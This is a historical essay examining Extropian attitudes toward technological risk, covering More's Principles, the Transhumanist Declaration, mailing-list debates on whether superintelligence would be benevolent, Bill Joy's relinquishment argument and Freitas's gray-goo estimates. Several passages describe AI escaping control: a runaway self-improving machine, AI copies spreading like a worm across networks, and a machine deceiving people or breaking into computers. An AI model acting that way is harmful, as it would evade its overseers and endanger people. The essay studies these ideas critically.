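More's model for risk was self-experimentation. He wanted people to be free to weigh the risks and benefits of, say, an unproven anti-ageing drug, act on their own judgment and take responsibility for the result. He promised to "vigorously resist" anyone who tried to impose a different judgment of what was safe. This position is reasonable for a drug, because the person who takes it can find out about it, can refuse it, and suffers most of the harm if it goes wrong.

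The argument fails when the risk falls on other people. Someone who lives near a laboratory that is modifying a virus has not agreed to the risk and may not know about the work. The researchers cannot usefully take responsibility for an epidemic, since they could never compensate all the victims. More also protects the individual by requiring any strict community within an open society to let its members leave. Leaving protects a person from a local danger, but not from one that affects the whole planet.

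Extending the consent rule to cover such cases does not work either. In 3.0 More defends a system in which people may try any idea "with the consent of those involved". If an experiment could kill everyone, then everyone is involved, and any one person could stop it by refusing. But any one person could also stop every power station that pollutes the air, which More plainly did not want. His remedy for pollution, private ownership of the air, would not help if the experiment killed everyone, because no owner would be left to charge for the harm. He needed a rule for how much risk people may impose on others without asking, and the Principles do not contain one.

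The Extropian Principles firmly reject coercion. In 1995 and 1998 More wrote that coercion was unacceptable even for "the purported 'good of the whole'". A ban on a dangerous technology is coercion for this purpose. Most libertarians accept force in self-defence, so he may have thought the exception too obvious to mention. In 2003 he added it, limiting the rule to the coercion of "mature, sound minds outside the realm of self-protection". Of all the changes made in the revisions, this one matters most for dangerous technology. People who are about to die in an epidemic can surely protect themselves by closing the laboratory responsible. It is much less clear whether they can close it ten years earlier because of a 1 per cent risk, and More did not say how probable or how near the harm must be.

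Someone can accept most of the Extropian position and still oppose a particular technology as too dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, a book arguing against building superintelligence. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the book's website, they say that if an invention endangers only informed and willing customers, the decision belongs to those customers. They do not treat consent as an absolute requirement, and they approve of London's coal burning, although it gave bystanders lung cancer, because industrialisation left the world better off. They object to superintelligence as "a very unusual case".

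### Artificial intelligence and benevolence

The Principles barely mention artificial intelligence (AI), though individual members discussed it at length on the mailing list. Versions 2.6 and 3.0 list it, between computer networks and neuroscience, among many technologies that will speed up a transformation of our lives "for the better". In 2003 More removed it from the series, along with neural networks and space migration. He gave no reason there, but he is unlikely to have done it out of worry about AI, because he kept "intelligent agents" and added a paragraph on technology "with inherent intelligence or adaptability".

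In the other relevant passage, More predicts that people will "co-evolve with the products of our minds". Version 2.6 has humans eventually "merging with our intelligent technology", while versions from 1998 on have them integrating it "into ourselves". In the later wording, the human absorbs the machine. If the prediction came true, there would be little reason to fear a conflict between people and machines, since they would be the same beings. But More does not consider a machine that stays separate and has its own aims, or one that becomes very powerful before any merger is possible, and he does not discuss how anyone would control such a machine.

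In the Principles, More never argues that such a machine would be kinder because it was more intelligent, though this is a common reason for not worrying about one. He praises benevolence, at greatest length from 1998 onwards, as a virtue that people should cultivate in dealing with each other. He defines it as a disposition to help and denies that it requires self-sacrifice. He argues that benevolent people are happier and more emotionally stable, and that others are more likely to treat them well in return. The last reason depends on some equality of power, because a being with nothing to gain or fear from humans would not need their goodwill.

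Some passages come closer to linking intelligence and kindness. In version 2.6, More wrote that studying decision theory and game theory reveals "the benefits of cooperation", and in version 3.0 he hoped that self-awareness would help people rise above the hostile urges left by evolution. Both passages concern people who are already trying to behave well. The Extropy Institute was more cautious in its FAQ, where it expected posthumans, the enhanced successors of today's humans, to have "greater potential for good or bad".

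The FAQ also lists a question about the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence, but a surviving copy has no answer to it. Many other questions in that copy are also unanswered, including those on religion and world poverty, so the FAQ was probably just unfinished.

### The Transhumanist Declaration

More listed particular technologies in the Principles and predicted that they would improve people's lives, so he could also have included a sentence about what might go wrong. This weakens one defence he could have made of these omissions, which is that the Principles were a statement of values. He wrote in 3.0 that they deliberately did not specify "particular beliefs, technologies, or conclusions".

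Other transhumanists wrote that sentence the same year. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association partly to bring together transhumanists of every political view. On 27 March, Bostrom (1998) circulated a draft of its founding statement in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*. By 8 April the text had a new name, which he announced in *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998).

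The March draft has much in common with More's Principles. Its signatories would support people's right to extend their own capacities and expect openness to new technology to work better than attempts to ban it. But the draft also calls for serious effort to understand the long-term consequences. It says it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", and that "it would also be tragic if intelligent life went extinct" in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. Calling both outcomes tragic understates the difference between them, because people can lift an unnecessary ban later. Still, the draft mentions extinction explicitly, even though it has only seven clauses.

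Bostrom credited More with commenting on a draft of this text, yet version 3.0 of the Extropian Principles, released about seven months later, did not mention extinction. More had evidently met the idea and did not think it belonged among his principles.

*The Transhumanist Declaration* later became more cautious. Baily, Sandberg, More and colleagues first wrote it in 1998, and the board of Humanity+, the association's successor, adopted the current wording in March 2009. The current version makes reducing existential risks an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding, and it omits the earlier sentence favoring openness over bans.

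Bostrom had already given the reasoning behind such a priority in "Transhumanist Values", where he denies that transhumanism entails technological optimism and warns that intelligent life could become extinct. He names three basic conditions for the transhumanist project: global security, technological progress and wide access to the results. He calls security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" because people who are extinct cannot become posthuman. This argument does not depend on distaste for technology, so an Extropian who wants progress "without end" has the same reason to accept it.

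Bostrom observes that 150,000 people die every day without access to technologies that might have saved them, and he takes this as a reason to move as fast as possible, other things being equal. Like More, he prefers doing something about a problem to complaining about it. Unlike More, he has ranked his values, and he puts survival ahead of speed when the two conflict.

Many Extropians would have found the consequences of his ranking hard to accept. Bostrom wants strong action against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, suggests that better surveillance could expose illicit weapons programmes, and accepts that society may need to restrict individual choices that substantially affect others. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, he adds that people could regard it as a crime against humanity to build a potentially lethal superintelligence without a thorough risk analysis and adequate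 safeguards. An authority able to enforce all this is close to what More called involuntarily imposed authority, and it could abuse its powers, as he feared. But More's alternative, voluntary improvement, offers no way to stop a laboratory that refuses to cooperate.

More came closer to Bostrom's position in a later essay, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. He denied that transhumanism entails "any belief in the inevitability of progress" or in a future without dangers, and he wanted transhumanists to ward off risks proactively. He called the Declaration "highly concordant" with his own Principles, whose 2003 version he still regarded as current. The two documents have similar aims but are much less alike on risk, since the 2003 Principles do not name extinction as something to prevent, let alone put its prevention first.

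## What did Extropians expect of artificial intelligence, and did optimism shape it?

Although the Extropian Principles barely mention artificial intelligence, Max More was planning a discussion of its dangers by 2000. That autumn, a subscriber named Brian told the mailing list that he and his colleagues had found a rival AI project, due to finish by about 2003, with a "significant (greater than zero)" chance of waking up. He wanted an organisation for AI like Foresight, which studied the prospects and dangers of nanotechnology. In *AI safeguards*, More (2000) replied on 6 November that he had already chosen it as a subject for a retreat in early 2001, with the working title "Machine intelligence: Threat or opportunity?"

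More wanted to compare a scenario he associated with Hans Moravec, in which machines improve themselves in a runaway process and leave people behind, with Ray Kurzweil's, in which people and machines develop together. He also wanted to discuss whether safeguards were feasible, and how to make the runaway scenario less likely by bringing humans and their technology closer together. So he evidently thought the threat was real. But he had already settled on this closer integration as one of the remedies, and transhumanists wanted it anyway.

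In March 2001, More asked subscribers which speakers they would like at the institute's fifth conference (More 2001, *EXTRO-5*). His outline for the session on friendly superintelligence included the question "Can we constrain future AIs?" followed by "Why relinquishment cannot work". Relinquishment means giving up a line of research because it is too dangerous. More left open whether people could control AI but had already decided that they could not refrain from building it. The ten candidates for the session included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, but not Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had made the best-known case for relinquishment the year before.

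The movement had no official forecast. In January 2000, More wrote that many Extropians had long expected a Singularity, but that only self-described Singularitarians had to hold this as a core belief. Those who thought AI would turn out well could have any of four reasons: past progress would continue, a decentralised economy would absorb the machines, people would merge with them, or a more intelligent mind would be kinder. A person can accept any one of these without the others, and More did not accept all four.

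### A surge, not a singularity

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the Singularity. Robin Hanson thought that conversations about it wandered too much to test the idea, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and the debate then continued on the Extropians' mailing list for two weeks in September. Hanson described the arrangement in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998).

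More was one of the thirteen, and he disputed two of Vinge's assumptions. Vinge supposed that superintelligence would follow almost automatically once machines reached the human level. More had no doubt that machines would reach that level, but he did not see why they would then advance so quickly. He argued that a faster mind is not necessarily a better one, borrowing Vinge's example of a very fast dog that still cannot play chess. Fast minds would also have to wait for the results of experiments. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

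Vinge also supposed that superintelligence would change everything within days or weeks. More disagreed and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He replied that Vinge's idea came more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. A superintelligence, he argued, would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved.

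More was trusting decentralised order here. He predicted that a superintelligence would be one participant among many and could not do much alone, for good or ill, but he did not predict that it would be good. His argument is mainly about speed, but it is also reassuring about safety, since gradual change gives people time to notice mistakes. Its weak point is assuming that the machine would pay for what it needs. A machine that could deceive people or break into other computers would still depend on the outside world, but it would not need anyone's consent. More also granted that millions of fast human-level minds working together would make impressively swift progress, and software is easy to copy.

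Eugene Leitl, a list member who often argued against comfortable views of AI, drew a much darker conclusion from copying. In September 2000 Leitl predicted that the first AI to take hold in the network would spread mutated copies of itself like a worm. Because copying is much faster than adding new computers, the copies would immediately run short of resources and have to compete. This process would also be unplanned and decentralised, but market competition is useful to others partly because participants have to respect property and contracts, and Leitl's programs would not have to.

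Hanson shared More's doubts about speed. On the list, Hanson (1998) said in *Singularity* that Vinge expected within a few years what most people would accept as possible over a billion years. In his comment for the discussion, he argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain is harder. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the previous century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers more capable, but their design problems had also become harder.

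These arguments come from economics and owe little to dynamic optimism. They also lowered expectations, which would be surprising if the forecast were based on hope. More said he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, and he would have benefited from Vinge's timetable.

The novelist David Brin, another of the thirteen, came much closer to basing his forecast on hope. He wrote that humanity needed a rapid increase in wisdom because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast. He believed a Singularity was highly likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". This is a good reason to want a Singularity, but it breaks More's rule against adopting attractive beliefs without evidence.

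### What the trends could establish

Kurzweil relied on trends more than anyone else, and More questioned him about them in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, an exchange published on 26 February 2002 (More and Kurzweil, 2002). In Kurzweil's simplest model, computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both therefore grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals and never becoming infinite.

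Moravec objected that innovations multiply one another's effects, so computing power should rise faster than knowledge. The two men then looked for the weakest assumption that would make the curve infinite. If power rises with the square of knowledge, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time and the curve becomes infinite on a particular date. Kurzweil concluded that only "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" separated More's surge from an abrupt break.

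Kurzweil preferred the version without infinities, but he added growing spending on computers to it, which made the growth rate itself increase. He calculated from data on twentieth-century machines that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2023 and of the whole human race by about 2049. He predicted the Singularity for around 2045.

More called this the most persuasive trend analysis anyone had produced, but he did not fully accept it. History since the Enlightenment had made him wary of arguments that progress was inevitable. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had taken decades to have widespread effects. As a consultant, he had seen companies buy good software and fail with it because they did not reorganise around it. He placed the Singularity between 2020 and 2100, most likely near the middle of the century. Kurzweil pointed out that their best guesses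 might be only five years apart.

Even if Kurzweil had the dates right, his equations describe only how powerful the machines will be, not what they would want or who would control them, so they are compatible with either a wonderful or a terrible outcome. Expecting a good outcome requires the further premise that more powerful technology will go on being good for people, as it mostly has been. Max More adopted that premise in the optimism clause of the Principles, which also projected progress from accelerating trends. Trend projection is therefore the reason most closely tied to Extropian optimism, but the optimism rested on the trends at least as much as it influenced how Extropians read them. Kurzweil had his own data and did not need More's clause to make his projections.

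Dynamic optimism clearly influenced More in this exchange by making him less confident. He worried that people would treat the Singularity as salvation that others would bring about, and called such people "Passive Singularitarians". He was extending his earlier criticism of passive optimism to the Singularity, which he thought would take hard work, wisdom and some luck. He also thought biological warfare might destroy humanity first. However, his example of passivity was people who hoped for a cure for ageing and did not exercise. He did not apply the criticism to anyone who assumed that AI would be safe because somebody else would make it so.

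Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, complained that Kurzweil had met the idea of influencing the Singularity with "blank incomprehension" whenever the two had spoken. This seems unfair, since four months earlier Kurzweil had told More that technology might go awry with profoundly disturbing consequences and that people needed to keep their eye on the ethical side. But Kurzweil also thought that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible", and he compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river. Someone who believes this can still try to steer progress, but only within narrow limits.

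Forecasts of AI on the list varied widely. A few weeks before Brian reported a project that might wake up by 2003, another subscriber complained that the AI community had repeatedly embarrassed itself with overconfident dates. This subscriber thought an intelligence explosion was becoming a real possibility, but that predictions were risky because the future is mostly unknowable.

### Merging with the machines

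More's main answer to the danger was that people would become part of the superintelligence. In 2002 he told Kurzweil that in Moravec's kind of Singularity "humans have no guaranteed place", because the machines advance rapidly "without the legacy hardware of humans". He granted that a single runaway AI was "entirely possible", but thought superintelligence was more likely to emerge from networks of computers and their users, or from closer links between people and machines. He called this assessment tentative and gave little argument for it.

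Merging with machines would remove the danger only if it happened early enough, and More's own reasons for expecting slow change suggest it might not. If companies need decades to adopt new software, people will presumably need at least as long to adopt brain implants, because surgery, regulation and ordinary reluctance would slow them down. A separate AI would face fewer of these delays. The obstacles that made More doubt a sudden Singularity could therefore make Moravec's scenario more likely than Kurzweil's.

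Kurzweil expected the machines to be human in a different way, because their intelligence would derive from ours. He thought researchers would reverse-engineer the brain by about 2029, and that the new intelligence would still carry "(our better) human values". He added that this was at least what people had to strive for. He was right to qualify the prediction, because copying the brain's design would also copy people's capacity for cruelty, and someone would have to make sure the better values prevailed.

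More's later question about merging, for the Singularity Summit at Stanford on 13 May 2006, was less comfortable. The summit took place ten days after the Extropy Institute announced its closure. The organisers gave each speaker a question in their press release, which Yudkowsky forwarded to another mailing list (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006). More's was whether people's emotional, social and ethical intelligence would keep up with "our expanding cognitive abilities". Anyone who asks this thinks that even enhanced humans can be intelligent without being good. Kurzweil's question was how humans would stay in control, and Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit.

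Merging with AI suits a dynamic optimist, who responds to a threat by looking for something constructive to do. More proposed to go further with what Extropians already favoured. He had wanted to overcome human limits since his teens, and would have recommended integration even if AI had posed no threat. The remedy may still be right, but he should have checked it more carefully, because it is easy to overrate a safety measure that one wants for other reasons.

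### Would a more intelligent mind be kinder?

Extropians disagreed most sharply about whether intelligence makes a being benevolent. In November 1996 a subscriber predicted that machines would be a great benefit at first, but later ones would find a typical human more wasteful than "mass murdering psychopaths seem to us". Max M, a different member from Max More, did not believe it.

Two weeks later Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, took the opposite view in a thread about "Singularity-worship". "The Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off," he wrote, referring to future superintelligent minds. He denied that this was faith. He argued that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, as when someone crosses a room for a tissue to stop an itch. A sufficiently intelligent mind, he reasoned, will question every goal, including those that evolution or its builders gave it, until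 it reaches one that justifies itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life and argued that it would be the same for every observer, and that a mind that could override its built-in goals would act on it.

Yudkowsky concluded that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it and spare us. If they don't, he wrote, then ethically speaking he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms". His confidence that people would survive rested only on his confidence that the outcome would be right. A day earlier, he had admitted that he could not disprove the existence of Powers not bound by ethics.

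The argument fails if a mind can simply have a goal and never question it. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing implausible in such a mind, although it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it. It could question every plan by asking whether the plan would produce more benches, yet never find a reason to question its goal. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to keep the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake.

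Yudkowsky's belief led him to oppose a safeguard. In December 1996 a member argued that human experience gives no reason to think superintelligence must bring better values, and suggested permanently fixing some values in a newly created mind. Yudkowsky replied in capitals that this line of thought was "the greatest known danger to humanity". He feared that a permanent rule to protect humans would interfere with whatever ethical system the mind would otherwise have discovered.

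Bostrom and Yudkowsky debated in December 1998 whether a superintelligence would act morally. Bostrom accepted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise what is good, but he considered whether it would be motivated to act accordingly a separate question, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He therefore wanted to build strong moral drives into a superintelligence and tie them to a moral system that valued human survival.

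Yudkowsky (1998) called Bostrom's remedy "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong, or if two of them conflicted. He imagined a machine with too rigid a definition of "human" that kept people alive for unimaginable lengths of time and forbade them to change, even to relieve their boredom. He thought programmers should instead make the AI seek correct answers. His objection was serious, since a small error in a powerful machine's instructions could be terrible. But it doesn't support his alternative, which depends on correct moral answers existing and motivating whoever finds them. Yudkowsky wrote that he hoped and prayed the machine's development would converge on them.

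Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagreed about timing. Bostrom argued that if postponing the Singularity by one year would dramatically raise everyone's chance of surviving it, it would be right to wait. Yudkowsky thought delay always made things worse, and compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that would run over anyone who tried to slow it down.

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had changed his position. A subscriber who wrote as Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly, saying that in the AI's place, Zero Powers would probably find humans unworthy of attention and resent their attempts to exploit it. Yudkowsky answered that an evolved human would feel this way, but an AI need not. Michael Lorrey was more optimistic. He argued that an AI made by humans would also be a product of evolution and would quickly grasp that it owed its existence to its creators. Yudkowsky was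 equally sceptical of this, replying that an AI would not automatically inherit its makers' evolved behaviour. He now said that a goal of friendliness would be there "because the programming team put it there". His later *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats benevolence at length as an engineering problem and describes the design that a benevolent AI would require.

Others took up the view he had dropped. J. R. Molloy told a sceptic that an AI's greater intelligence would bring "greater compassion", and that anyone who doubted this was projecting their own callousness onto the machine. He also expected confidence in friendly AI to rise as the mailing list became friendlier. Leitl replied that humans are intelligent and yet cause more agony than any other species, because intelligence lets them pursue their aims on a larger scale. He added that cats or weasels would have done worse in our place.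 Molloy then conceded that intelligence was not enough and that sanity mattered more. In doing so he gave up the inference from intelligence to compassion, since he would now have to explain why a superintelligence should be sane.

Molloy also suggested that AIs would love people for making them happy. In a message that Samantha Atkins quoted on the list, Leitl answered that this could work only while the two sides were equals, which they would soon cease to be once the machines began to improve themselves. More's point in the Principles that others repay benevolence also holds only between equals.

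None of these members defended the inference by appealing to optimism as an attitude. Yudkowsky argued from the structure of goals and Molloy from the nature of sanity. However, Molloy dismissed a doubt by diagnosing the person who held it, much as More had dismissed the student protesters at Oxford. Yudkowsky had likewise attributed the fear that the Powers would find humans insignificant to an evolved paranoia about being replaced, in 1996. Evolution could just as easily explain why people expect kindness from a powerful, parent-like being.

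### How Yudkowsky explained his mistake

In September 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his early errors. One of them, *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), describes how he learned to love technology as a boy, before he had thought much about it. His father used to say that the present system of regulation would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. Yudkowsky came to see history as a struggle between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. When people said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he thought they were seeking applause or planning to regulate it out of existence.

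Yudkowsky still thought in 2008 that much of this was sound. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good drugs. He wrote that his error was to assume that avoiding his opponents' mistakes was enough to make him right. Pournelle had warned that one careless seal on a pressure suit is fatal in space. The young Yudkowsky read the warning but did not absorb it, because he read everything through a filter he described as "Hope. Optimism. Looking forward to a brighter future."

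He says he first noticed a threat to the survival of intelligent life in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about nanotechnology. He blamed himself for having been too attached to the expected benefits, but he did not re-examine the conclusions he had reached in that frame of mind. He had already planned to build AI as fast as possible, and now he decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He lost his original reason for the plan and immediately found another, so something other than those reasons was probably behind it. This is the best evidence in the essay that hope influenced his judgment about AI.

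It explains why Yudkowsky hurried, but he gave other explanations for his belief that AI would be benevolent. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces the belief to his attachment to intelligence. His parents had told him that experience mattered more, and had used this to end arguments about religion. He concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When someone later told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being good, he took this for the same evasion. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to build his own ethics, and that nobody could explain cooperation to a chimpanzee, so "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) also blamed "a mysterious view of morality". A high regard for intelligence and a confused view of ethics are both different from optimism about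 technology, and a pessimist could have both.

These essays were written ten or more years after the events. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) admits that others who were present had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events or even the year. His old messages confirm that he believed superintelligence would be moral, and that he rejected delay in 1998. They seem to contradict the claim that he overlooked extinction until 1997 or 1998, since in December 1996 he was already writing about the greatest danger to humanity and about people ground up for atoms. The two are compatible because he later remembered noticing a threat to all intelligent life descended from Earth, which would have included the Powers. If the Powers replaced humanity for good reasons, he would not have regarded the future as lost.

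### Did the optimism cause the forecasts?

Yudkowsky's testimony cannot show that the Extropians made him an optimist, because he got his technophilia from his father and from a book he read at nine, before he joined the list. Many other members were probably also technophiles before they joined, since a movement that advertised optimism, longer lives and smarter minds would attract people who already expected technology to deliver them. If Extropians were more hopeful about AI than other people, this could be because hopeful people joined.

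The disagreements on the list are better evidence because they partly control for that selection. Bostrom, Leitl, Molloy and Yudkowsky all chose to discuss the future among Extropians, yet they reached incompatible conclusions about whether a superintelligence would be kind, so any optimism they shared did not decide the question. Argument could also change minds. Yudkowsky moved from certainty about benevolence to treating it as a design problem while he was still a member, and Molloy conceded some points to Leitl. But the people who post most are seldom typical, and thousands of subscribers read these debates without leaving any record of what they thought.

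Optimism may have affected which options people considered more than it affected how likely they thought each outcome was. More allowed that a runaway AI was possible, and Yudkowsky came to think that a careless design could be disastrous. But More had ruled out relinquishment before his conference session began, Kurzweil thought nobody could halt the process, and Yudkowsky compared the process to a truck. Someone could reach the same view without optimism, by reasoning that if one laboratory stops, a less careful one will continue. The Extropians also had good reason to welcome that argument, since stopping would have meant giving up the longer lives and greater intelligence they hoped for. Even Bostrom, who took the possibility of failure very seriously, spoke of postponing the Singularity by only one year, and only hypothetically.

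## How did Extropians respond to warnings of catastrophe?

In the spring of 2000 the Extropians had to publicly defend their view that giving up dangerous research was neither possible nor right. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had called on humanity to give up the most dangerous work in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he had helped put the Unix operating system on the internet and had worked on the software that became Java.

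### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. His argument starts from self-replication: an engineered germ or a tiny robot could make copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. For the new technologies, knowledge might be enough, so a small group or one angry person could do damage on a scale that only states had managed before. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, with no clear line between peaceful and military uses.

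Joy cited two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Joy rejected two ways of escaping the danger. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the colonists. Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, which meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". To enforce it, he wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, on a much larger scale, and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations even if they would suffer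 greatly for it. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action.

His model was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. That decision shows that a state can give up a dangerous technology out of self-interest, and the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and chemical weapons later built on it. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for about two decades. There was also no commercial market for weaponised anthrax, whereas everyone would want cheap manufacturing and cures for disease.

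### More's reply

When news of the essay reached the Extropians' list in March, M. E. Smith predicted that many members would disagree with Joy, because he thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". Another subscriber replied that the end of "humanity as we know it" was a separate matter, and one that many transhumanists would welcome. Ken Clements, who had already read the essay, expected it to be "a watershed event".

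Max More replied on 7 May with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He began by accusing Joy of ignoring the people who had studied these dangers for years, particularly at Drexler's Foresight Institute. The accusation was only partly fair, because Joy had spoken at a Foresight conference in 1989 and had recently reread Drexler's chapter on the dangers, where he found some of the proposed safeguards naive.

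More then argued that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that offered wealth, health and military power, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He accepted what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, in which developers give up particular dangerous designs when safer ones are available, for example by building nanomachines that stop working without some ingredient rare in nature. But he thought careless or malicious developers would ignore even these limits. If responsible people stopped, only the irresponsible would have the technology, so open societies had to develop it faster and work on defences.

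More took catastrophe seriously, since he argued that Joy's policy would make one more likely. His argument depends on the assumptions that a ban would mainly restrain responsible people and that defence can keep up with attack. The first is plausible for a voluntary ban. More gave little support for the second, which is the main point in dispute for self-replicating weapons because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

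He dismissed genetic engineering as "an insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. He gave no reason, although germs already replicate and engineered plagues were Joy's most concrete example. He conceded that runaway superintelligence had received less attention than nanotechnology and that people should think harder about how to limit it. His main remedy was again for humans to absorb the machines, this time on the model of Microsoft and Cisco, which embraced disruptive inventions instead of suppressing them.

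More's second objection was that relinquishment is unethical. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal damnation. More agreed that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction with little sacrifice. But he thought Joy, like Pascal, had skewed the argument by overstating the chance of success and understating the sacrifice. The comparison is weak in one respect, because critics of Pascal usually object that an infinite stake makes even a tiny probability decisive, whereas Joy relied on estimates of 30 per cent or more.

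More objected to delay because people would go on dying of disease and old age, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity". Suppose a cure for ageing is coming and a ten-year halt would delay it by ten years. At 150,000 deaths a day, the halt would lead to about 550 million deaths, or 9 per cent of the six billion people then alive. If it also lowered the risk of extinction by more than nine percentage points, it would save more of those people than would die because of the delay.

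The calculation is different for a permanent ban. Everyone would eventually die of old age, so someone who counted only people now alive and was sure of a cure for aging would accept an enormous risk of extinction to avoid the ban. Someone who also counted future generations might well choose the ban, because aging, unlike extinction, doesn't stop people from having children. Max More used the same word for both kinds of loss and did not discuss this difference.

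Near the end he went further, writing, "Like Nietzsche, I find mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate." Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he said, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress. He had already written that Joy seemed to value safety, stability and caution above all, while he himself valued the relief of suffering, challenge and the drive to overcome limits. Evidence about risk could not settle this disagreement about values. His argument is also an odd defence of progress, because a species must survive to make progress.

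More told his readers to "check our flight equipment as we prepare for takeoff", but did not say what they should do if it failed the check. He gave journalists an even simpler message in his 18 May press release, telling them that Joy "would have us give up our future".

### Could nanomachines eat the biosphere?

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex and a keynote participant at the Extropians' 2004 summit, also responded to the debate that Joy had started. He studied the danger of "gray goo", in which self-copying machines consume living things as raw material. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) used calculations to examine how fast this could happen and whether anyone would notice in time.

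The simplest machine he thought could do it has two molecular arms and a small computer. It would contain about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and he assumed it could build its own mass in about 100 seconds. The machines would be mostly carbon, and all living things contain enough carbon for a swarm of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. If nothing slows the growth, the swarm's mass at time *t* is *M*₀e^(*t*/τ), where *M*₀ is the starting mass and τ the replication time. A swarm starting from one machine would therefore convert the biosphere in 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) seconds, or about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

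Freitas then looked for limits on the swarm's speed. Drifting on the wind from one place, it would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker who released machines at a million sites could reduce this to 40 minutes. Shortages of elements such as sulphur might slow replication by up to 41 times. Waste heat is a much tighter limit. With foreseeable designs, the machines would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built, and if they worked too fast they would boil or burn their own food. A swarm slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C, near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to finish. Freitas concluded that in every scenario he examined, a vigilant monitoring system would probably detect the swarm early enough for defenders to stop it.

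The 20-month figure depends on the machines being inefficient. Drexler thought near-perfect processes might one day release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas calculated that a swarm of such machines would need only about 14 hours for its last doubling at the same 4 °C of warming. He replied that no known design came close to this efficiency, and that machines able to digest every kind of living matter were likely to be wasteful.

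He also described airborne machines that would run on sunlight and carbon dioxide. They would dim the sun by a detectable 1 per cent after 1.85 days and blot it out after 2.0, leaving about three and a half hours to respond. Better dust monitors might give an earlier warning. As a defence, he imagined machines that cannot copy themselves, carrying nets fine enough to catch the dust. Launched from a million sites, about one for each town, they could sweep the whole atmosphere in a day, but people would have to build and position them before the attack.

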